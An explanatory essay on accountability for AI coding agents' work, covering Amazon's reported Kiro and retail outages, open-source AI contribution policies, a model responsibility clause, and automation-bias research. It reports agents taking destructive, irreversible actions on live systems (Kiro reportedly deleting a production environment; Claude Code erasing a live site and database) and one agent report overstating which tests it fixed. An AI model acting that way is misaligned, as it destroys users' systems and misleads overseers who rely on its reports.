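The person nearest the failure shouldn't be the only one to face these questions. If the answer to one of them is no, that person deserves less blame, and the next step is to find out who arranged things that way. The online shop's reviewer had the authority to reject the payment change but perhaps not the time to understand it. If a manager's target left the reviewer too little time, the manager should answer the same questions.

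The answers should describe what people could do in practice. A reviewer may have a formal right to block any change, but if managers have overruled every reviewer who tried, that right gives the reviewer little control. But an engineer who didn't read a plan the agent displayed can't claim to have lacked the information.

The four questions only help to settle who deserves blame, and how much. Answering yes to all of them doesn't prove that somebody is at fault, and any duty to explain or to pay remains even if every answer is no.

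### Amazon's Kiro outage in December 2025

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to GeekWire's account, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system in mid-December. Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours and affected Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on AWS. Deleting and recreating an environment is an ordinary technique with infrastructure as code. It does little harm to a test copy, but users of a live system lose access until the rebuild is finished.

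Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The problem was a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions given to whoever uses it. Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action.

Amazon and the newspaper agree that Cost Explorer failed in one region and that an AI tool was involved, but they disagree about whether AI was a cause. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon called the tool's involvement a coincidence and said that the staff member had "broader permissions than expected". The two accounts also differ on a second incident, which the newspaper's sources attributed to AI tools and which Amazon says didn't affect AWS. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere within Amazon. In its statement,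 Amazon called the December interruption brief without giving its length and didn't address the reported decision to delete the environment, so the reported length and the deletion decision rest on the newspaper's sources.

Amazon is right that the role mattered. With narrower permissions, the agent couldn't have deleted the environment, and an engineer shouldn't rely on an agent's judgement as the only safeguard. But the role explains only why the deletion was possible. If the sources are right, it happened because Kiro chose that method, and a person with the same permissions might have hesitated to delete a live system. An investigation should therefore examine the agent's choice as well as the role.

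"User error" also doesn't specify which user made the error. The engineer who ran Kiro may not have been the person who configured the role, and the four questions may have different answers for each.

The engineer probably had some authority to stop the deletion. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action by default. However, a senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without human intervention, so they may have given up the chance to stop it beforehand. Whether the engineer had enough information depends on whose expectations "broader than expected" refers to. If the engineer didn't expect those permissions either, they lacked the most important fact. Neither side has said how much time the engineer had to notice the plan and stop it. Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use for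 Kiro and was tracking adoption closely. That goal pressures engineers to choose the agent, but it doesn't require them to use it on a live system.

The people who set up the role, and those who decided to let one person change this system without a second person's approval, had more control in some respects. They made those decisions before the incident, presumably without an outage to deal with. Letting an agent inherit all of its user's permissions is arguably a design fault in itself. Amazon's remedy included mandatory peer review for production access, which changes the working conditions rather than the engineer. The senior employee also called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". If that is right, managers could have foreseen them too.

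Amazon publicly blamed "user error", which most naturally refers to the engineer. GeekWire and Engadget don't report any disciplinary action, so it isn't clear whether the engineer suffered the kind of consequences Elish has in mind.

### The dispute over Amazon's retail outages in March 2026

Three weeks later Amazon was disputing another Financial Times report, about its shopping website. Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026) describes four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. The newspaper obtained a briefing note that staff received before a 10 March meeting about the outages. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted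 changes" among the factors. It also mentioned new uses of generative AI without fully established safeguards. Roytburg reports that the reference to AI-assisted changes was deleted before the meeting and that the newspaper had seen both versions.

In its reply, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident that did involve AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again attributed the incident to user error, but added that its systems had allowed the error to have a broader impact than it should have.

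Nobody disputes that the outages happened, that staff met to discuss them, or that bad advice from an AI tool contributed to one. The dispute is over how large a part AI played overall, and the two sides may be counting different things. Amazon's figure covers incidents within a single week, whereas Roytburg says the note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. The wording differs too. An engineer who follows an AI tool's advice but makes the change by hand has made an AI-assisted change without any AI-written code. Both accounts could be largely accurate, although that wouldn't explain why somebody deleted the reference.

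The engineer who followed the wiki advice could have rejected it. Whether they had enough information depends partly on whether the tool showed the source of its advice and the age of the page. The people who maintained the wiki or connected the tool to it were better placed to know that some pages were out of date. Amazon says it has since updated its internal guidance.

The Financial Times and Amazon also disagree about whether Amazon introduced a new rule. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cites a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes. The newspaper attributed the rule to Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the meeting. Amazon denied having such a requirement, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). Treadwell might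 have proposed a rule that Amazon dropped or never adopted, but neither side has said so. CNBC separately reported that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

The hypothetical rule that senior engineers must sign off AI-assisted changes shows how a safeguard can create a new moral crumple zone. A senior engineer would clearly have the authority to stop a change, but the rule would provide no extra time or information for reviewing it. It might also bring the engineer dozens of changes a week from colleagues whose tasks the engineer had never seen. If one of these changes caused an outage, the senior engineer's name would be on the approval. To make the sign-off meaningful, a company would have to reduce senior engineers' other work or limit how many changes reached them.

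Quinn (2026), who advises companies on their AWS bills, argues in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Amazon has been making its engineers responsible for more than they can control. Quinn points out that Amazon laid off thousands of people, pushed the rest to use AI tools, and then blamed humans when something broke. Roytburg puts the cuts at roughly 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. None of this shows that the layoffs caused any of the outages, and Quinn doesn't think the outages were unusually frequent or severe.

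Quinn's better evidence is that Amazon published two demands for a correction in three weeks when the story was about AI, while Quinn can't recall AWS ever publishing one about an ordinary outage. Amazon sells Kiro to customers, so it has a commercial reason to prefer explanations in which a person, rather than the agent, was at fault. That is a good reason to want the evidence behind those explanations, though they may be true.

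### Engineers who choose the agent and engineers who don't

An engineer could accept Elish's account of the pilots and still deny that it applies to software. Pilots don't choose their autopilot or decide what it can control, and when it disconnects they may have only minutes to save the plane. An engineer can often pick the agent, decide which systems it may touch, try its work on a copy first, or decline to delegate a risky task. An engineer who gives an agent full access and stops watching has chosen to give up control. On this view, "whoever ships it owns it" is fair as well as convenient, because the person who released the change had the last good chance to stop it.

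*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a case that fits this objection well. Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation treated the live system as duplicates that were safe to delete, and it erased the live site and a database holding years of course data. Claude Code has settings that make it ask before acting. Grigorev later wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it both make and execute the changes. He recovered the data with help from AWS support.

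Judging from Nolan's account, the answer to all four questions is yes for Grigorev. He could have stopped the agent, made it ask first, or checked what it was about to delete, and Nolan mentions no pressure from a deadline or manager to use it. Calling him a moral crumple zone would be a mistake, and he doesn't claim to be one.

But many engineers don't choose their tools so freely. Nolan reports that companies have started pushing engineers to produce more code with AI, often without proper oversight. One anonymous Amazon engineer told her that people were becoming so reliant on AI that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". Some of that may be automation bias, and one engineer's impression doesn't establish what happens across Amazon. Still, if managers track agent use and output but not how carefully engineers check the code, an engineer who slows down to read everything will look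 worse than colleagues who don't.

This reply has a limit, because being told to use an agent is different from being told to give it access to everything. An engineer could meet an 80% weekly target on test code alone, so the target is a poor excuse for choosing to give the agent full rights over a live database. The engineer has a much better excuse if the team's standard role came with those rights, the engineer couldn't see or change them, and checking each action would have meant missing a deadline. Most of the blame then belongs to whoever set up the role and the deadline, although the engineer still has to explain what happened and help repair it.

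Amazon's engineer in December probably falls between Grigorev and an engineer with no real choice. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know who configured the role, whether the engineer could see how much it allowed, and what happened to people at Amazon who missed the 80% goal.

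## Writing a policy that says who answers for an agent's work

Whether Amazon's engineer deserved blame depends partly on what the company had told its engineers to do, and outsiders rarely see such rules. Open-source projects publish theirs because they take code from people they have never met. This makes their policies easy to compare, although a project doesn't employ its contributors and usually doesn't run the systems that use its code.

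### What the Linux kernel and LLVM ask of contributors

Contributors to the Linux kernel add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to each change. The line certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that the person has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add this line, because only a human can legally certify the statement. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, make sure it meets the licensing requirements, sign off, and take full responsibility for the contribution.

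The certificate covers where the code came from, so a person could truthfully certify code that doesn't work. A second document, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, also requires contributors to understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. If they can't, maintainers (the people who look after a part of the kernel and decide what goes into it) may reject the submission without a detailed review. Dave Hansen, who added the guidelines in January 2026, wrote in the Linux kernel documentation (2026) that they contained no fundamentally new rules.

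The kernel's developers also wrote instructions for agents. An agent that looks for bugs must try to reproduce any nontrivial bug, write and test a fix, and state plainly what it could not build or test. It must never send anything itself. If an agent ignores these steps, the submitter still answers for the result.

LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, adopted its policy because nuisance contributions made with language models increased during 2025, according to *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. The project had managed without a formal ban until then. Under LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy*, contributors may use any tool, but they must read and review everything it generates before asking anyone else to. They should be able to answer questions about the work, and the policy strongly recommends that they write the pull request's description themselves.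 It also asks them to send only work that benefits LLVM enough to justify the effort of reviewing it.

LLVM is stricter than the kernel about what agents do in public. It bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, and it bans review tools that post comments no person has checked. The kernel's maintainers, by contrast, have introduced a review bot called Sashiko, according to Posch (2026) in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*.

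| | Linux kernel | LLVM |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The human who submits the change and signs it off | The contributor, who always counts as the author |
| Must they understand the code? | Yes, and be able to defend all of it | They must read all of it and should be able to answer reviewers' questions |
| What must they disclose? | Tools, prompts or a summary of them, the parts affected, and testing. No special tag since October 2026 | Substantial tool-generated content, in the pull request or commit message |
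| What may agents not do? | Sign off a change or send anything themselves | Act or comment without human approval, or fix issues set aside for beginners |
| What follows a breach? | Maintainers may reject the work without detailed review | Maintainers ask for a justification, can label the work "extractive", and can have moderators lock the discussion |

Both policies name one person, and their penalties apply mostly before the merge. Neither sets a consequence for a contributor whose change passes review and breaks something a year later, or requires the reviewer to read with particular care. They exist largely to protect maintainers' time. They meet Bovens' test of accountability because contributors must explain themselves to someone who can refuse their work. A company also needs rules for what happens after the merge, because it will run the code.

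### Banning, disclosing or ignoring the tool

Some projects refuse AI-written code altogether. Gentoo, a version of Linux, voted in April 2024 to forbid contributions made with the help of language tools like ChatGPT, citing copyright, quality and ethics. A month later NetBSD, another operating system, said it would presume such code to be "tainted" and let nobody add it without written approval from its core team. Posch writes that most open-source projects have now banned or heavily restricted AI contributions, but gives no count. Some people at LLVM also wanted a stricter policy. DevClass quotes one who thought that an overly permissive policy "betrays the duty of care we have to our users", and another who wanted to ban AI contributions.

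A ban spares a small group of volunteers from settling open questions about copyright in generated code, and it lets a maintainer turn down a contribution in one sentence. But a ban, like a disclosure rule, depends on contributors being honest about the tools they used. The kernel project has tried relying on that honesty.

For much of 2026, the Linux kernel project required an "Assisted-by" tag in the description of any change made with an AI tool. The patch *Add an Assisted-by mention to submitting-patches.rst* warned that leaving it out "may impede the acceptance of your work". At first the tag had to name the model. In July, Christian Brauner's *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026) objected that this gave software companies free advertising and gave reviewers almost no information. In the kernel documentation from September, the tag was shortened to "Assisted-by: LLM", with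 room to list other analysis tools.

Developers still disagreed about the purpose of the tag. One suggested it would be more useful to know how much the model had done, and gave sample labels ranging from "translate commit message" to one for code that the submitter didn't understand at all. In the July thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026), a supporter of removal argued that the data was flawed and the project's reason for collecting it was unclear. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, replied that the tag was already useful for many changes in the parts of the kernel he looks after. At least one maintainer was deleting the tags before accepting changes.

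Sasha Levin then proposed removing the tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports Levin's figures, which showed that about 10% of 18,533 changes in a forthcoming kernel release carried the tag, although developers believed that AI use was much wider. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others deliberately ignored it. At a meeting in Prague on 8 October, maintainers decided to drop the requirement, and Kroah-Hartman now supported dropping it. It was gone from the documentation by early November.

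Linuxiac reports that the Linux kernel's separate guidelines on generated content were to remain unchanged, and these ask contributors to be open about their tools, their prompts and how they tested the result. The headline of Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the change. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report from the meeting that maintainers still want this information, but in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of changes to reviewers. So the kernel has mostly moved disclosure from the permanent description of each change to the conversation with the reviewer. LLVM's labels are likewise meant to help reviewers, not to track which parts of the software a model wrote.

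LPAR objects that when serious defects turn up, nobody will be able to tell whether a model wrote the code. The tag wouldn't solve this, because most users of AI apparently leave it off. A company can do better, because its own tools can record which agent ran without relying on anyone's honesty.

The low rate of tagging isn't very surprising given the incentives. Under the kernel's guidelines, maintainers may ask for extra testing of generated work, review it at a lower priority than human work, or reject it. A contributor who discloses using an agent risks a slower review that they could avoid by keeping quiet. A company that wants truthful disclosure should ensure that it disadvantages the engineer as little as possible. A company that tracks how much its engineers use agents could have the opposite problem, with people labelling their own work as agent-written to meet a target.

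Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, would rather ignore the tool and asks only that developers understand what they are doing. He suggested sarcastically that the project might as well forbid compilers. The comparison is weak, because a compiler has a long record of use and an agent's new change has none. But his main point holds up without it, because a standard of understanding applies equally to code that a person wrote, copied or generated, and a reviewer can test that understanding by asking questions. Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, argued in the same discussion that clear expectations about AI are still needed even if some contributors don't follow them. That seems right too, since honest contributors can still learn what to do from a rule that people sometimes break.

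One of Torvalds' own changes, posted the same month, tests his standard. According to The New Stack, which Slashdot quotes, Claude Code wrote the implementation, tests and first documentation under his direction, and he ran the performance tests himself. Reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of two operations. Torvalds passed further work to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had worked on the same problem before. Nothing failed in use, and people also write race conditions without AI. But one of the world's most experienced kernel developers directed the work and missed the fault, so a rule that the submitter must understand the code can't replace review by a second person.

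Most companies would probably do best to hold every change to the same standard and disclose anything that would affect how a colleague reviews it. A note such as "An agent wrote the retry logic, and I haven't tested late confirmations" would have helped the online shop's reviewer far more than a tag.

### One owner or several

The kernel and LLVM both follow "whoever ships it owns it", and so do some companies. Oxide, a server maker, published its internal guidance on language models in December 2025. Employees remain responsible for whatever they produce, with or without automation, and engineers must review generated code themselves before a colleague does. The guidance also warns against regenerating a whole change in response to review comments, because the reviewer then has to start from scratch. LLVM similarly objects to contributors passing maintainers' feedback straight to a model,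 mainly out of concern that they learn nothing.

When an agent's work has one owner, there is always someone to ask, and that person can't assume a colleague has checked it. The owner also has a reason to refuse work they don't understand. Ververs and colleagues cite research linking clear roles to psychological safety, and they expect friction within teams when developers have different ideas about how to work with agents. A team that hasn't named an owner will probably argue about those differences only after an outage.

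But one owner can't control everything that affects the work. Someone who contributes to LLVM can usually choose the tool, take as long as they like, and drop the work if they want to. An employee may have to use a particular agent, with permissions that another team set, to meet a manager's deadline. Copying LLVM's rule word for word into a company handbook would make that employee a moral crumple zone, "fully accountable" even for the results of other people's decisions.

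Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, voluntary guidance that the country's media and technology regulator published in January 2026, divides responsibility more widely. It asks organisations to limit an agent's access in advance, to allocate responsibilities among senior decision-makers, product teams, security teams and users, and to decide when a human must approve the agent's actions, such as before an irreversible one. This matches "responsibility follows control" much better, but sharing responsibility among so many groups lets each one blame another.

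The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because one person can owe the first explanation for a change while several people have duties to prevent a failure. Project managers have long divided responsibilities in tables called responsibility assignment matrices. As Ververs and colleagues describe them, these separate primary responsibility for a result from carrying out the work, supporting it and reviewing it. A team could list an agent as carrying out the work, and perhaps as supporting it, but never as having primary responsibility.

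### One rule for every change or rules by risk

A single rule is easy to remember, and nobody has to decide which category a change belongs to. People can get that decision wrong. For example, the file that sets the shop's network timeout looks routine, so a team that sorted changes by appearance would probably have classed it as low-risk. But if every change needs the same close reading, people will soon stop reading any of them closely.

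Neither the kernel nor LLVM applies one rule to every contribution. The kernel's guidelines exempt spelling fixes, automatic renaming and similar chores, and provide for more scrutiny the more of a contribution a tool generated. The amount generated is a poor guide to harm, because one generated line in a payment system can do more damage than a thousand in a test. Amazon's reported and disputed sign-off rule has a similar flaw, because it would have sorted changes by the author's seniority and use of AI. LLVM makes one exception, for a bot that uses a language model to maintain certain build files, and will judge any future exception on its merits. During the kernel's argument over tags, Brauner suggested dropping the general rule and letting each part of the kernel require whatever disclosure its maintainers needed. The people who know a system best would then set its rules, but anyone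 who works across several parts would have to learn several sets.

Developers already seem to delegate more or less depending on what is at stake for them. Choudhuri and colleagues asked 448 Microsoft developers how much autonomy they would accept from AI in different tasks. According to a summary by Wu and colleagues, developers accepted less autonomy when they were responsible for the outcome and more when the task was demanding. Developers with more AI experience or a greater tolerance for risk also accepted more.

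The first result suggests that naming an owner has a drawback, because the owner may keep work that an agent could have done well. Most companies would accept that for payment code but might not for internal scripts, which is a reason to attach heavier duties only where a failure would be serious. The findings are about what developers would accept, so they don't establish that making people answerable changes what they do. The two task effects can also conflict, since developers will have to answer for some of the work they most want help with.

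Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 people who use coding agents about how much autonomy they give the agents. The answers varied much more between developers than between activities. If that holds within a single company, the supervision a risky change gets depends a good deal on who picks it up. A short written list of systems that always need extra care would reduce this variation without slowing down other work.

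### Writing down the terms of one task

A policy covers all delegated work, but a team can also write terms for a single task. Schmalbach (2026), in *Software Delegation Contracts*, calls such terms a delegation contract. The contract has four parts: the task, the agent's authority, the work package the agent must return, and the context in which somebody accepts or rejects the result. Most delegation already has all four, but people leave them implicit in a prompt, permissions and the team's habits.

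Schmalbach tested what happens when they are explicit. The experiment used a program of about 600 lines and ten tasks, such as fixing a check that compared seconds with milliseconds. Two of Anthropic's models did each task, sometimes from an ordinary bug report or request and sometimes from a contract. The contract listed the goal, what was out of scope, the files and commands the agent could use, the tests expected and the evidence it had to report. A few extra runs used a fixed report template, bringing the total to 64. Hidden tests and automated checks determined whether the work was correct.

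All 64 runs passed, with or without a contract, and no agent changed a file it shouldn't have. Under a contract, 93% of reports listed the changed files with reasons and 80% included known limitations, compared with 7% and none under ordinary prompts. Across 30 matched pairs, reviewers' average score for evidence rose from 3.90 to 4.73 out of 5. The score improved in 22 pairs and got worse in none. The gain was larger for the weaker model.

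The reviewers were AI models from the same family as the agents, which limits how much a human team can conclude from their scores. The result is also slightly circular, because the contract required evidence and the reviewers were scoring evidence. The counts of what the reports contained are more convincing. Every agent wrote a section on remaining risks when the template required one, and none did otherwise. Adding that requirement takes little effort. The contracts raised token use by 13% and running time by 38%, or about 12 seconds a task, not counting the time a person needs to write the contract.

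Every change was correct, so the experiment couldn't show whether better reports help reviewers catch a bad change. They might, but a fuller report could also reassure a reviewer who ought to be worried. One of the ordinary reports described four failing tests as fixed when only two had been failing, and one of the three reviewers didn't mark it down for the error.

A contract might have helped the online shop. Having to fill in "expected tests" might have made the engineer think about what could go wrong with a payment, and having to list limitations might have led the agent to report that the simulated provider never confirms late. Neither is certain, because a form can't supply a requirement that nobody has thought of. For small, easily reversed tasks, a team can reasonably skip the contract and require only the report.

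### A model clause

Under the clause below, each change has one owner, and the people who control other parts of the work have separate duties. The platform team runs a company's shared tools, test systems and access roles. "Listed systems" are those where a failure would cost customers money, expose their data or be hard to undo.

1. The delegating engineer answers for the change. Before the agent starts, the engineer writes down the goal and anything the change must never do. Before asking for review, the engineer reads the change and can explain it without consulting the agent. The pull request includes the task, the parts an agent wrote, the tests the engineer ran, and whatever remains untested.
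2. The reviewer answers for the approval. The reviewer checks the change against the task as well as reading the code, and declines any change that they lack the time or knowledge to judge. Nobody may penalise a reviewer for declining.
3. The manager answers for the working conditions. The manager gives engineers and reviewers enough time for these duties, names a specialist to review changes to each listed system, and sets no target for output or agent use that conflicts with them. The manager may exempt routine changes from a full reading if the team's own records show that they rarely fail.
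4. The platform team answers for what agents can reach. It gives agents only the access their tasks need, shows engineers what that access allows, and prevents agents from changing listed systems without a person's approval. It keeps test systems realistic and tells engineers about known gaps.
5. After a failure, each of these people explains their own part. The company doesn't discipline anyone for an honest mistake made while following this clause. An engineer who repeatedly submits work they can't explain may not delegate to agents until they have completed further training.

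Under this clause, the shop's delegating engineer would have to explain why the task never mentioned double payment. The reviewer would have to explain why they approved a payment change without a specialist's knowledge, unless the manager had never named a specialist, in which case the manager would have to explain that. The platform team would have to explain why the simulated provider never confirmed a payment late, and whether anyone had warned the engineers about it. A company is most likely to neglect the third duty, because it costs money every week, while the other duties mostly require attention. If the company drops it and keeps the first two, engineers will be held responsible for reading they had no time to do.

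## Whether holding people accountable makes them check automation better

When the engineer who delegates a change is accountable for it, people know whom to ask if it fails. Many policies are also based on the assumption that accountability prevents failures because engineers check an agent's work more carefully when they expect to answer for it. Psychologists have tested this idea since the 1990s, mostly on students and pilots in simulated cockpits. Accountability reduced errors in some experiments and had no measurable effect in others, and much of this variation is probably due to how the researchers imposed it.

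### Omission and commission errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. It leads to *omission errors*, in which a person misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it, and *commission errors*, in which a person follows the aid's wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it. The online shop's staff arguably made both. The reviewer accepted faulty retry code from the agent, and nobody looked for double payments because the automated tests reported no problem.

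*Automation*, Linda Skitka's report to NASA, describes the classic experiment, which she ran with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Eighty students each flew eight short flights in a simple simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned them the aid was sometimes wrong, but said the map and gauges were always right.

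Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct reading was on the same screen.

Even so, students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A company that frightened its engineers into ignoring agents could therefore lose more than it gained. It needs engineers to check agents' work where it is likely to be wrong, which is harder to ask for.

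Skitka attributes both kinds of error to reduced vigilance and to diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible for a task they share. Students who agreed that the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). They answered that question after flying, so some may have been explaining away a poor performance. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that Skitka's team also attributes the errors to people's liking for mental shortcuts and their tendency to treat computers as authorities.

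Skitka's later studies seem to weaken the authority explanation. They used written scenarios about an aeroplane, a car and a nuclear plant, which gave the computer's advice alongside the gauge readings and stated how reliable each was. People showed no general preference for the computer. This suggests that the students in the simulator mostly failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking and deciding to trust the computer. If so, accountability could work, because someone who expects to be questioned has a reason to look.

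### When accountability reduced errors

In an early study, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996), Burdick, Skitka and colleagues reported that people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were less prone to automation bias in a simulated cockpit. They found this in two groups of participants, but people who see themselves as accountable may simply be more careful to begin with.

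In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held some participants accountable and not others. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, counts this as one of only two studies published by then on accountability in people working with automation.

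In the other study, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with help from an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable. So accountability may help most when the aid is often wrong. This is partly bad news for software teams, because engineers whose agent is nearly always right have few reminders to check its work.

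According to Wilkins, an authority figure was present during the experiment in both studies, which is rarely the case when an engineer reads a pull request. Wilkins therefore had 40 people play a simulation with an automated partner and no researcher in charge. Half expected to be interviewed afterwards about their decisions, while the rest were told that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how many resources they shared with the partner and in the scores they and the partner achieved, but not on the other eight measures, including workload and how ready people felt to justify their choices. Because only one group thought that anyone was recording the game, the differences may come from being observed rather than from expecting an interview.

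### Pilots and recruiters who didn't check more

The researchers who ran the student experiments also tested professional pilots in a simulator with modern computerised displays. Holding the pilots accountable made no significant difference to their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it, and they made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data. They also couldn't assign a sense of accountability at random, so the result doesn't show whether feeling accountable makes pilots careful or careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

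The effect may be weak because professional pilots already know they must answer for a flight, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. The same may be true of experienced engineers, in which case a new ownership rule would have the least effect on those who already take responsibility for the work they delegate.

The pilots' accounts of their own checking were also unreliable. In the simulator trials that Aviation Today describes, nearly all of the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. The pilots later said that the warning alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire and that leaving the engine running would be safer. In the accountability study, pilots also tended to "remember" seeing confirming signs that had never appeared. An engineer who sincerely says "I checked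 the agent's work" may therefore be wrong, which is a reason to keep records made at the time of the check.

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested a statement of responsibility much closer to what a company handbook might say. Participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI system that displayed its recommendations on a dashboard. Some received only general information about the system, others were told that it could make errors, and others were told that they were responsible for the decision. The researchers expected both instructions to encourage checking, but only the warning about errors did. People who checked more tended to choose more suitable applicants.

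Skitka's team had found a similar pattern in the cockpit. They divided 144 students into one-person and two-person crews and gave them one of three kinds of training. The first group learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, and the second that they had to. The third group also had to verify them, but was taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them as well. Out of six wrong instructions, the first group followed an average of 3.84, the second 3.31, and the third 2.59. Only the third group did significantly better than the others.

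Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid had no effect, which suggests that routine permission prompts may not help either. Adding a co-pilot also made no difference, although both crew members were responsible for monitoring. The co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to solve as well, so was more like a busy reviewer than an idle one. None of the measures reduced omission errors, probably because being told to verify the aid's instructions doesn't help when the aid gives none.

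A person can accept responsibility for a decision without knowing what might be wrong with it. An engineer who is told only that they are responsible for a change still doesn't know where to look for mistakes. Telling them that agents on their team often don't account for duplicate requests gives them something specific to check.

### Who asks, what they ask and when

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied accountability since the 1980s, told Government Executive in 2017 that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. He said it helps when people know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves to an audience they respect, don't know what that audience thinks, and are under no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

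Tetlock's explanation assumes that people avoid unnecessary mental effort. If they know what the audience wants to hear, the easiest course is to say it. If they don't know, they have to imagine the objections a well-informed critic might raise, so they examine the evidence more carefully. If they have already committed themselves, the easiest course is to defend the decision. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes it worse. According to Wilkins's summary of their review, the benefits were usually greatest when people learned, before making a decision, that they would be accountable to an unknown audience.

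*Do the Right Thing* tested how accountability affected staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to, rather than the most accurate information.

Engineers usually know what the people they answer to want. Suppose the online shop's manager wants the payment fix released tonight and has complained about slow reviews all month. A reviewer accountable to that manager has a strong reason to approve the change, and telling the reviewer to "take ownership" could add to the pressure. If the reviewer instead expected questions from a payments specialist whose concerns were hard to predict, they would have more reason to consider what happens when the payment provider confirms late.

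The effect of accountability also depends on what people are accountable for. The cockpit participants who improved were accountable for accuracy or for overall performance, so checking the gauges served their own interests. An engineer whose manager counts merged changes has a reason to check less, because careful checking reduces that count. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University, concludes from three case studies that automation bias is more likely when an organisation's goals conflict with its policies for using a system. An organisation has this conflict if, for example, it requires engineers to read changes carefully but rewards them for speed.

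Timing matters because working with agents leads people to commit early. By the time a colleague reviews the payment change, the engineer who delegated it has already accepted the plan and told the manager that a fix is coming. Questions at that point tend to make the engineer defend the plan, and questions after an outage do so even more. A colleague who asked "How would we know if this charged someone twice?" before the engineer accepted the plan would be more likely to get a thoughtful answer.

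Even a motivated person needs to be able to check with reasonable effort. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations from an AI reduced over-reliance when checking its answer was easy compared with solving the problem unaided, but could increase it in other cases. Asking people to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation also helped. For a coding agent, this could mean having the engineer write down the cases that the tests must cover before reading the agent's tests.

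Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that time pressure and productivity targets can make accepting an AI's output the rational choice for an individual. In Spatola's own research, using systems that give direct answers was associated with growing reliance, after which people became worse at spotting even obvious errors. The essay is about government officials and gives no figures, but engineers with a queue of changes and a weekly target face much the same incentives.

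### Programmers working with coding agents

Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and noted that research on automation bias in modern AI-driven workplaces was still limited. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) have since run an experiment close to delegated engineering, reported in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six programming tasks to complete with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with a fault that made the automated checks fail, and one with a fault that the checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

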